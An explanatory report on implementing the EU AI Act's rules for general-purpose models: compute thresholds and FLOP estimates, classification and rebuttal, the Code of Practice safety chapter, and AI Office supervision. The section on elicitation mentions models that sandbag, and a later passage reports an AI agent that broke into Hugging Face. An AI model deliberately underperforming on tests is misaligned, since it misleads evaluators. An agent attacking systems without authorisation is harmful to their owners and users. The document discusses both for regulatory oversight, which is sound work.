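The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, has supported work on the AI Act since 2020 and did much of the scientific groundwork. After the December 2023 political agreement on the Act, the JRC ran an internal study with two outside experts, who found that the chapter on models needed more scientific work. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the JRC and the AI Office, which was still recruiting its first technologists, managed a pool of 15 external experts. These experts wrote six reports and commented on the draft guidelines. One report proposes judging modified models by how their behaviour changes, which would deal with the fine-tuning problem more directly than the one-third rule.

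*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), the report on compute, recommended counting all computation that directly changes a model's parameters, unless a specific exclusion applies. It also recommended that companies notify the Commission once they commit the resources for a training run. The guidelines take much the same approach on both points.

The paper acknowledges that much of its advice rests on limited data and informal conversations with AI companies' employees, because few companies publish their training methods. It also says that its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. Officials had to turn this advice into guidance that companies could apply within weeks, because the providers' duties were about to start.

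### How to calculate training compute

A provider can estimate training compute from the model's design or from the hardware. For the design-based method, the guidelines give a formula that suits many large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token, with about two to run the model forwards and about four to work backwards through it and calculate corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the systemic-risk threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it comes to 1.2 × 10^25, just over. The model crosses the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, but users would notice no change at that point.

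The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the training run achieves. If 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second run for 60 days (5.18 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, they perform about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. That is about twice the threshold, which the company would have passed on day 29.

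Officials can compare the two to verify a company's declared figure, as Erben and colleagues suggest. Suppose a company reports 1.2 × 10^25 for its 100-billion-parameter model and has the chip records above. The figures agree if utilisation was really 23%. Otherwise, the company may have restarted the run several times, or used the chips for further training that it left out of its estimate. A lawyer can demand the records under Article 91, but somebody on the case team has to know that 23% would be low and ask why.

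The threshold is an exact number, but the guidelines accept an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 could have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25 and still have estimated properly. The Commission allowed this margin because providers have to make their first estimate before the main training run starts, when they know the plan but not how it will go. They also have to document their assumptions, which probably helps an investigator more than a tighter margin would.

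Under the guidelines, all operations also count equally for legal purposes, whatever their numerical precision. Engineers might otherwise disagree about how to count them, because chips can perform more operations per second when each number has fewer digits, but each of those operations does less work.

### Cases that strain the count

The short formula applies to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few. Such a model might have a trillion parameters, with 50 billion active at a time, and be trained on 20 trillion tokens. Using the total number of parameters in the formula gives 1.2 × 10^26 operations, far above the threshold. Using only the active parameters gives 6 × 10^24, which is below it. The second figure is much closer to the number of operations the chips performed, which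 is the legal measure. An official who didn't know the formula was meant for dense models would therefore overestimate by a factor of 20.

Distillation is harder because the legal rule itself gives an odd result. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and the student has 20 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of the threshold. Under the guidelines, the student's developer need not count the compute used to train the teacher, even though the student may have inherited a good part of the teacher's ability.

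If one company makes both the teacher and the student, the student might share the teacher's classification. The Commission treats everything a provider does after the large initial training run as part of the same model's life, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that blur the boundaries between models. But the exclusion for teachers' training compute would have little effect if every in-house student inherited its teacher's status. The guidelines don't resolve this, which matters commercially because companies commonly sell small models derived from their large ones.

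The rule for synthetic data, meaning training material generated by another model, is more careful. If the data are private, the operations used to generate them count towards the 10^25 threshold, including those for discarded material. A company that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the operations for all 100. If the data are public, the operations don't count, because nobody can reliably tell synthetic text on the internet from other text. A company close to the threshold could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data. This would give its competitors useful material, so it may not be worth much, but a technologist reviewing draft rules ought to spot this kind of loophole.

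In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and is adjusted according to how well it does. Generating the attempts takes computation too. If the 100-billion-parameter model at 9 × 10^24 generates 2 trillion tokens of attempts and then trains on all of them, generation adds about 4 × 10^23 and training about 1.2 × 10^24. This brings the total to 1.06 × 10^25 and moves the model from below the threshold to above it. The guidelines therefore tell providers to keep tracking the total throughout a model's life, but do not require them to count the training of reward models, the separate models that score the attempts.

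Lawmakers had less reason to worry about any of this when they drafted the Act. Initial training on large amounts of text, known as pre-training, then made up 90–99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its combined index of benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and dated the change to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. The timing doesn't prove that they caused the change, but if reinforcement learning adds more ability per operation than pre-training does, two models with the same total compute can differ a great deal in ability.

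Better algorithms are a problem for a compute threshold even if compute is counted perfectly. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays from McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The disclosure covers only most of the models, so the largest may have used more.

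This is a bigger problem for thresholds of 10^26 FLOP, which Anthropic called a starting point when it supported California's AI law SB 53, than for the EU's threshold of 10^25. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP would fall below the higher threshold but exceed the EU's eightfold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower figure to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures, but a company deserves some credence when it asks for a rule that would burden it more than others.

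The European threshold has given regulators time, though perhaps not much. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate continued, about 15 months from now developers could achieve with 10^25 FLOP what takes 10^26 today.

The threshold will also catch more models than need close oversight. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues thought a compute threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Raising the threshold would catch fewer models but miss more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. No single figure fixes both problems, so the Act needs ways to include or exempt individual models.

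### Designation and rebuttal

The Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, only if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's size, its benchmark results and how widely people use it across the EU, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*. The last criterion, unlike the others, could bring in a model of modest ability that has an enormous number of users.

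The distilled student is an obvious candidate for designation. An official would compare its benchmark results with those of leading models, check that the tests were fair, and look at who uses it and for what. If the Commission designates the model, the heavier duties start when it notifies the provider. The provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision.

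The Commission can also designate a model whose provider didn't give the required notification. In that case the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine for failing to notify the Commission.

Exceeding the compute threshold of 10^25 creates a presumption that a model meets the legal condition, which is having capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model at 9 × 10^24 that matches the most advanced models therefore also meets the condition, and according to the guidelines, its provider owes the heavier duties without any designation. But only the compute threshold and the rule on modified models trigger notification, so the provider could owe those duties without having to tell the regulator that the model exists.

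A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but it has the burden of proof and must submit actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe anything else relevant to the model's capability, such as the architecture, the training data and the tools the model will use. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. This will be easier for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than for one at 10^26, because the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold.

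A company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a training run that went badly, and got a model two years behind the leaders, would have a good case against classification. Its case would get stronger over time, since the Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level. Arguing that a model is safe because it refuses dangerous requests would not work, because the Commission counts refusals as a mitigation. A provider can't use mitigations to escape classification, although they help it meet its duties afterwards.

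A harder case falls between these two. A developer might remove all virology from the training data so that the model never learns the subject. This could count as a mitigation or as evidence that the capability is absent, and the guidelines list data curation among the information relevant to capability. But the model may still match the leading models at everything else, including cyberattacks. The officials would have to decide how much one missing ability matters, and would also want to confirm that it is missing.

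While the Commission considers the arguments, the provider still has all the heavier duties. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts them, those duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or turn out to have been wrong, and the Commission may still designate the model later.

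### Compute or capability

The argument for compute, mostly as Erben and colleagues give it, goes like this:

1. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.
2. More capable models can do more harm, through misuse or by pursuing goals that nobody intended.
3. A company can estimate its training compute before it starts and know the total before release.
4. Outsiders, such as cloud companies, can check the figure without seeing trade secrets.
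5. Compute is expensive, so the duties fall on companies with the money to carry them out.

Therefore, regulators should use compute to pick out the models that need closer attention.

Distillation, reinforcement learning and better algorithms have weakened the first premise. It still holds as a rough tendency, which is enough for a first filter but not for a final classification. The same changes weaken the fifth premise, since a small company can now distil a strong model cheaply. The second premise is reasonable for dangers such as cyberattacks, but it leaves out harm that comes simply from reaching many people.

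The third premise is the strongest, because a company has to reserve its chips months ahead, when there is no model to test yet. The fourth is sound for training runs that a company declares. For undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues discuss monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers, neither of which the AI Office can do by itself with a formula.

Those who prefer capability-based criteria start from the wording of the Act, which defines the relevant models by what they can do. They argue that a regulator should therefore measure capability directly. This is a strong argument, and the only good defence of using compute instead is convenience. But the argument assumes that someone can set a score whose meaning will stay the same. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, after which they no longer separate the best models from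 the rest. An official who wrote a benchmark score into law might have to replace it before the first case reached court.

Their own method suggests a way around this, because it puts many benchmarks on a single scale, so models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. A regulator could then define the most advanced models as those scoring within a certain distance of the current leader. This would fit the legal definition well, but it would make planning harder for companies, because whether a model counted would depend on what their competitors had released.

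Capability criteria also depend on companies trying their best on the tests. Companies now have an incentive to do so because high scores help sell models. If a high score brought legal duties, a company near the threshold would have a reason to submit a low one, and could get it by testing the model carelessly, without lying outright. Training compute is harder to understate, because hiding half of a training run means hiding thousands of chips and their electricity bills.

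AI companies have recently discussed a measure between the two, pre-training loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories use loss, along with other measurements, to set voluntary limits on their own progress. Kaplan (2026) then published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss would reflect improvements in pre-training methods that a count of operations misses. But it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the source of many recent gains, and two companies' figures are comparable only if they measure on the same text. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees real drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit.

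It is probably best to use compute to decide which providers must notify the Commission, and capability to decide which of them keep the heavier duties. The Act already does something close to this for models above the compute threshold. Below the threshold, the Commission has to find the strong models itself, using published benchmarks, alerts from the Scientific Panel and its staff's knowledge of the market. It could adopt a delegated act that adds a capability benchmark as a second trigger for notification. Its technologists would then have to specify which tests to run, with what tools and how many attempts, and update the required score as the leading models improved.

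## Turning risk assessment into a code of practice

Article 55 requires providers to test models with systemic risk and mitigate the risks, but it doesn't specify how thorough the tests must be, who should check them or how much risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, offers providers one set of answers. Its safety chapter expands the article's four duties into ten commitments, with appendices on testing models and protecting them from theft.

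### What signing the code does

The code is voluntary and creates no binding obligations of its own, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. It is easy to confuse with the Commission's guidelines and harmonised standards, which are also voluntary for companies.

| Document | Who writes it | Effect on a provider |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Parliament and the Council | Binding, with fines for breaches |
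| Guidelines | The Commission | Not binding, but they show how the Commission will enforce the Act |
| Code of practice | Outside experts, for general-purpose models | Voluntary, and a signatory can use it to show compliance |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies | Voluntary, but following it creates a presumption of conformity |

The AI Act is a kind of product safety law and relies heavily on harmonised standards, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, by the American think tank CSIS. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, who drafted the code, described it in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as a possible bridge to such a standard.

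The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can therefore show compliance by adhering to it, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than with other methods. But *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. If a signatory follows every measure and its model still helps somebody cause a disaster, the Commission can investigate whether the company broke Article 55. The Commission can't fine a signatory merely for departing from the code, though the same lapse may well breach the Act.

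In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that companies that don't sign the code compare their own measures with it, and warned that they might receive more requests for information. AI Office staff know where to find the test results in a signatory's report, but may have to work out which of a non-signatory's documents covers which duty.

### Thirteen drafters and the AI Office

AI Office staff organised the drafting, but outside experts wrote the text. The Office appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). It chose the 13 for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests, and to balance gender and geography. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with systemic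 risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the risk assessment group, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio chaired the technical mitigation group, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the governance group. These three and six vice-chairs wrote the safety chapter.

The AI Office's opening consultation closed in September 2024 and drew 427 submissions. Work on the text began in October, and model providers had their own workshop on 23 October, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The experts presented a first draft on 14 November, which received 354 responses, a second on 19 December, which received 336, and a third the following March. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed in all, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

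The code was drafted quickly for a technical document of such scope. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, which favoured organisations with staff to spare. The final version still came ten weeks after its deadline of 2 May 2025, leaving companies about three weeks before their duties began.

The AI Office kept control of the legal questions around the code, such as which companies it would apply to. The safety chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the heavier duties, and say they told the Office so repeatedly. But the actual number depended on the compute threshold and the Commission's guidelines, which the drafters did not control. After publication, the Commission and the AI Board assessed whether the code was adequate. The Office now chairs the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up to help apply the code consistently.

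The arrangement gave the Commission expertise it had not yet managed to hire, while its AI Safety unit had no permanent head. But AI Office staff would have to enforce wording that other people had settled. When a company disputes what a phrase means, the staff will need to know why the drafters chose it, and those who followed the working groups closely will have an advantage over later recruits.

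The Commission used a code again in 2026, for marking and labelling AI-generated content. That code is separate from the transparency chapter of the general-purpose code. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that it supports labelling duties that began on 2 August, and that the Commission has also designed three optional icons for those duties.

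### From framework to model report

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces it in full. The chapter's steps are easiest to follow with an example, such as a company whose new model is very good at programming and so might help criminals break into computer networks.

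The company first needs a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it manages systemic risk. The framework sets out when the company will run quick tests during development, the risk levels it distinguishes, the protections each would require, and when it expects its models to reach the next level. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

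The next step is to identify the risks. Every signatory has to examine four of them:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack more damaging;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
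- harmful manipulation, where a model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must consider examples such as discrimination, loss of privacy and environmental damage, but here it is free to conclude that none of them is systemic for its model. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios, such as a criminal group using the model to shut down a hospital's computers.

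The company then analyses each risk. It tests whether the model can find and exploit flaws, and also looks at evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as past attacks and what competing models can do. It uses risk modelling to connect the two, working out what the criminals would still need, such as money, access or skill. Finally, the company estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a range of probabilities and a sum in euros, or a word such as "moderate", so two companies could describe the same danger in ways that can't be compared.

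To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the company defines risk tiers. For the four listed risks, the tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The programming company might define one tier as finding familiar flaws in small programs, and the next as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. It also has to leave a safety margin, because its testers may have missed something and the model may improve after release. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, both individually and together. Otherwise, it has to add protections and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict or withdraw it.

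Protections come in two kinds. Safety mitigations limit what users can do with the model, for example by training it to refuse certain requests or by giving only vetted customers access. They must withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them. Security mitigations protect the model from theft. At a minimum, the company must plan for dishonest insiders and for a group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model weaker than one anybody can already download is exempt from the security commitment, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

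The company sets all this out in a Model Report, which it must normally give the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate its reasoning. It includes the relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A technologist who reads these samples can see whether the model failed a hacking task because it lacked the skill, because it refused, or because the test software crashed. For its most capable models, the company normally has to update the report at least every six months.

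The remaining commitments require the company to assign responsibility for systemic risk up to board level and to keep records for at least ten years. The company must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, within deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health.

### How hard the testers must try

A model that fails a hacking task at the first attempt may succeed when testers give it a code editor, more computing time and 50 tries. Researchers call the work of drawing out such abilities elicitation. Some models may also sandbag, which means recognising a test and deliberately performing worse.

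The experts tried several ways to turn this research problem into a requirement. In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they called for "best-in-class" elicitation to bring out a model's full abilities. They listed methods such as fine-tuning, better prompts and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. But they had no test for whether a company had done enough, and asked readers how to tell whether an evaluation was thorough.

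The second draft of the code counted the engineering hours a company spent. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dropped this indicator, explaining that it didn't suit the size and structure of many providers and would not be sufficient anyway. Dropping it was right, because a team can spend 1,000 hours on poor prompts, and a company that automated its testing would have looked careless by logging fewer hours.

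The third draft described the goal instead. Testers had to look for the upper limit of a model's current and reasonably foreseeable abilities, with effort proportionate to the risk. They also had to reduce the chance of the model deceiving them, and to match the elicitation skills that people who might misuse it would realistically have.

The final version is stricter in one respect. The third draft noted that some misusers might be unable to draw out everything a model can do, so a company could have argued that its testers need only match those people. In the final text, matching the misusers is only a minimum, and the company must use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques. It must also test the model with the tools its customers are likely to give it.

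Other changes loosened the requirement. The final version no longer requires testers to find the upper limit of foreseeable abilities, although its definition of elicitation still refers to the full range that testers can probably reach. The third draft required results to meet the standard of a major machine learning conference or leading journal. The final version replaces this with three general qualities: soundness within the test, relevance outside it, and reproducibility. One of the few numbers left is a guideline that testers should have at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

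The company still chooses the techniques and writes its own risk scenarios, including who the attacker is. A company that assumes a lone amateur sets itself a lower minimum than one that assumes professional criminals. A technologist at the AI Office should therefore read the scenarios before the test scores.

The rules on outside evaluators changed even more. The first draft called for enough independent testing before release and named the AI Office as one of the bodies that could do it. Some participants objected to the Office's role, and others doubted there were enough competent evaluators. In the third draft, the experts replied that the Office need not take part before release, and they gave companies until November 2025 to find assessors.

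The final code has no such grace period, but it lets a company do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the company searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty.

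The second exception is easy to abuse, because the company decides what to pay evaluators and when to contact them. If the offer is unattractive, every evaluator may turn it down. The company has to justify its use of the exception in the Model Report, so AI Office staff can at least ask to see the offer.

The final code also narrowed what outsiders have to do, from assessing the systemic risk itself, as in the third draft, to evaluating the model. For example, an outside team may find that the model can break into a network, but the company alone judges how dangerous that is.

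### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

Under the code, the provider is the first to decide whether its model can be released. It defines the risk tiers, chooses the safety margin, applies both to the model and releases it if satisfied with the result. The first draft would have required providers to specify when a decision needed input or authorisation from outsiders, including the AI Office. The final version only requires them to describe whether governments or other outsiders influence their decisions, and a provider can answer that they don't.

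The AI Office normally gets the Model Report by the release date, but a company does not need the Office's approval to release the model. A company that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay. By the time officials have read the company's reasoning, the model may have millions of users. The Commission can still use its powers under Articles 91 to 93, and only the courts can overrule it, but it has to build a case first.

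Suppose two companies each have a model that can complete six out of ten realistic network break-ins. One company puts its next risk tier at five, so it has to add protections before release. The other puts the tier at eight, lowers it to seven as a safety margin and releases its model as it is. Both tiers are measurable and based on capabilities, and both companies have written a justification.

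The code does not give officials a number they could use to reject the second company's tier, so they would have to show that the company's justification is inadequate. They might argue that a model with this success rate would already let a small gang attack many hospitals at once, or that a margin of one is too small when better prompts could raise the score by two. Because the dispute is about evidence, a lawyer would need a technologist's help to win it.

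There are good reasons to let providers decide first. They know their models best, and the Act does not require the Commission to approve each model before release. Any fixed limit might also be out of date within months. But the provider profits from a release, while other people bear most of the harm if its judgement is wrong. A provider that sets strict tiers may also lose customers to one that doesn't.

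Unlike any company, the AI Office can read all the signatories' unredacted frameworks side by side, and it could use them to publish minimum tiers for the four listed risks. This would not require a new law, because signatories have already agreed to interpret the code in line with the Office's guidance. Companies would still make the first decision, but a public authority would set the minimum standard.

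### Objections and replies

Critics of the code worry about the industry's influence. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that broad discretion for providers and industry involvement in standard-setting could weaken the limits on AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision. The drafters point to their independence and to the hundreds of participants from universities and civil society as well as companies.

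The drafts support both sides. Several requirements became weaker during drafting. The first draft would have had companies publish their frameworks and reports with redactions, while the final code requires only summaries, and only where needed to deal with systemic risk. The third draft would have had companies promise not to retaliate against workers who reported risks to the AI Office. The final code lists this only as one example of a healthy risk culture, though EU whistleblower law still applies.

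But companies also lost some arguments. Providers complained that checking whether they had followed their own frameworks would create too much paperwork, and the third draft dropped the check. The final code restored it. It also restored the six-monthly reviews, in the form of updates to the Model Report.

Industry influence may matter most in the glossary. A measure can count as "appropriate" if it follows best practice, and the code defines best practice as what providers of models with systemic risk accept among themselves. If all the leading companies test too little, a signatory could defend its own approach by pointing to the others. The code often, but not always, requires the state of the art, which it defines as going beyond best practice.

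A related complaint is that the code is vague, since so much depends on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate". The drafters replied that numerical indicators were open to "specification gaming", in which a company meets the number but defeats its purpose. They asked signatories to interpret unclear terms with the goal of reducing systemic risk in mind. This is a convincing reason not to count engineering hours, but it is less convincing for risk tiers, where even an imperfect minimum would give officials something to enforce.

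Companies have also objected to the burden. The drafters reduced the commitments on systemic risk from 16 to ten, partly by merging some, and allowed small companies to write less detailed reports. The European Commission replied in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* that signatories would have less administrative work than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The comparison is fair because the legal duties apply whether or not a company signs.

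The burden is harder to justify for companies well behind the frontier. The drafters wrote the chapter for a handful of leading providers. Because the compute threshold will soon cover many more, they urged the Commission to raise it or give companies a quick way to contest their classification. The exception for similarly safe models is of limited help, because a company needs detailed knowledge of the safer model it uses for comparison. An established developer can use its own previous model, but a newcomer usually doesn't know enough about a competitor's model to use it.

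The code may also age quickly. In July 2025 its drafters gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models, and all three are now far behind the leaders. References to the state of the art should keep some requirements current without a new text. To keep the others current, the drafters asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases. But under the third draft, signatories would have to sign any update, so a company might be able to keep to the old version.

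AI agents are an early test of the code. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes a model's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is a poor fit for agents that adapt as they work. They are more positive about the code, which they say demands much more than the Act to prevent misuse. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and experts told Soares that it illustrated the dangers of cyberattacks and loss of control. Both are among the code's four listed risks, so the drafters' categories still fit a year later, though their testing methods will probably need replacing sooner than the categories do.

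### Who has signed

The Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, as Kroet reported. Its September 2026 list was shorter, with 21 companies that had signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Cohere. The safety chapter probably doesn't affect many of the smaller firms, because it applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

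Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, the most demanding part of the code. It did not sign the transparency and copyright chapters, which are meant for every provider, so it has to show by other means that it meets its duties in those areas.

Meta has not signed any part of the code. When it refused in July 2025, it argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta has a point that the Act never mentions risk tiers or 20-day evaluations, though the code's stated purpose is to help providers meet existing obligations without adding new ones. Meta is free to propose different methods, but by staying outside the Signatory Taskforce it has probably given up a say in how the AI Office and Meta's competitors decide what the code's vaguer terms mean.

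## The daily work of supervising model providers

AI Office staff have to check on Meta as well as the companies that signed the code, mostly without alleging a breach. Supervision means staying in contact with a provider and reviewing what it sends. An investigation is a case about a suspected breach by a particular company. A sanction is a penalty, normally a fine, that the Commission can impose at the end of such a case. An order to restrict or withdraw a model is none of these, because its purpose is to reduce a risk. The Commission could order changes to a dangerous model without fining its provider, or fine a provider for withholding documents about a harmless model.

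According to a European Commission FAQ, in the year before enforcement began, officials used technical dialogues with providers to improve how the companies assessed and mitigated systemic risks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, describes the approach as very cooperative. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so this description reflects the providers' perspective.

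Officials may request information as part of supervision, to fill a gap in their knowledge of a company they trust. They may also do so as part of an investigation, to collect evidence against a company they distrust. Article 91 requires the Commission to state the legal basis and purpose of each request, so the recipient can usually tell which kind it is, but outsiders can't. A press report of an "investigation" may therefore describe only a written request for information.

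### What reaches the Office

The longest documents are the Safety and Security Frameworks and Model Reports that signatories send under the code. If 15 providers each had one leading model, the Office would receive 30 reports a year from their six-monthly updates alone, more than one every two weeks.

A framework covers both engineering and who in the company is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which includes a checklist for providers, covers four responsibilities that a framework has to allocate. Oversight means supervising how the company handles systemic risk, and ownership means managing the risk itself. Support and monitoring means helping the risk's owners and checking on them, and assurance means confirming, usually through an audit, that the whole arrangement works. The people with these responsibilities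 also need money, staff, information and computing power. An official might therefore ask whether whoever owns the cyber risk can get enough computing time to test for it, since they might not if the product team controls the chips and has a launch to prepare.

Serious-incident reports are shorter and more urgent. The Act only tells providers to report "without undue delay", which the code turns into deadlines for a first report:

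| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A company that investigates an incident slowly can therefore report late without missing the deadline, so officials should ask when its engineers first saw warning signs. Signatories must also send an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Meta, which is not a signatory, only has to follow the Act's vaguer wording.

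Other information comes from people outside the companies' compliance departments. The AI Office has opened three channels for them, and the European Commission promises to treat what they send as confidential.

| Channel | Who can use it | Whom they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | Providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
| Whistleblower Tool | People who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models | Those providers |
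| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on somebody else's general-purpose model | The model's provider |

An ordinary user can use the Complaint Tool to complain about ChatGPT, which is a system, but not about the model it runs on. Few users will know which of the two caused the problem, so someone at the Office has to work it out.

Technologists can quickly test some complaints. If someone says that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, a technologist can run the same prompt 50 times and see how often it gives that advice. A whistleblower's account is harder to check from outside the company but may be more useful, since an employee can know about tests that the company left out of its report.

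Confidentiality gets difficult to maintain once a case opens, because the company under investigation gains access to the file. In the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk and a colleague supported the safeguards for access to the file but asked for stronger protection of third parties who give the Commission information.

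Staff also watch the market themselves. In November 2026 the Office gave an overview of recent technology, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, to the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents commercial and non-commercial interests (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Watching the market matters most for providers that have never heard of the Act or hope to avoid it.

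### Reading a model report

Providers send their Model Reports to the Office in confidence, and no provider appears to have published one in full. A hypothetical report on a model's hacking ability can show what a technical reader would look for.

Suppose a company concludes that its model poses little risk because it failed at all 30 realistic network break-ins it was given, with one attempt at each. A model with a true success rate of 9.5% would still fail all 30 about 5% of the time (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05), so the result can't confidently rule out a rate of nearly one in ten. At that rate, an attacker with 50 independent tries would have a 99% chance of getting in at least once. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that lacks a skill tends to fail for the same reason every time. The company may well be right that the risk is low, but it has to show why the attempts failed.

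The reader would look for the reason in the transcripts, but the code's minimum of five random samples may be too few to show it. If the model refused three of the 30 tasks, the chance that five samples include a refusal is 1 − (25 × 24 × 23)/(30 × 29 × 28), or about 43%. If it refused nine, the chance is 86%. A reader who finds even one refusal has good grounds to ask for all 30 transcripts.

It also matters which model the company tested. If the company ran its tests in March and kept training the model until June, it tested a weaker model than the one it sold.

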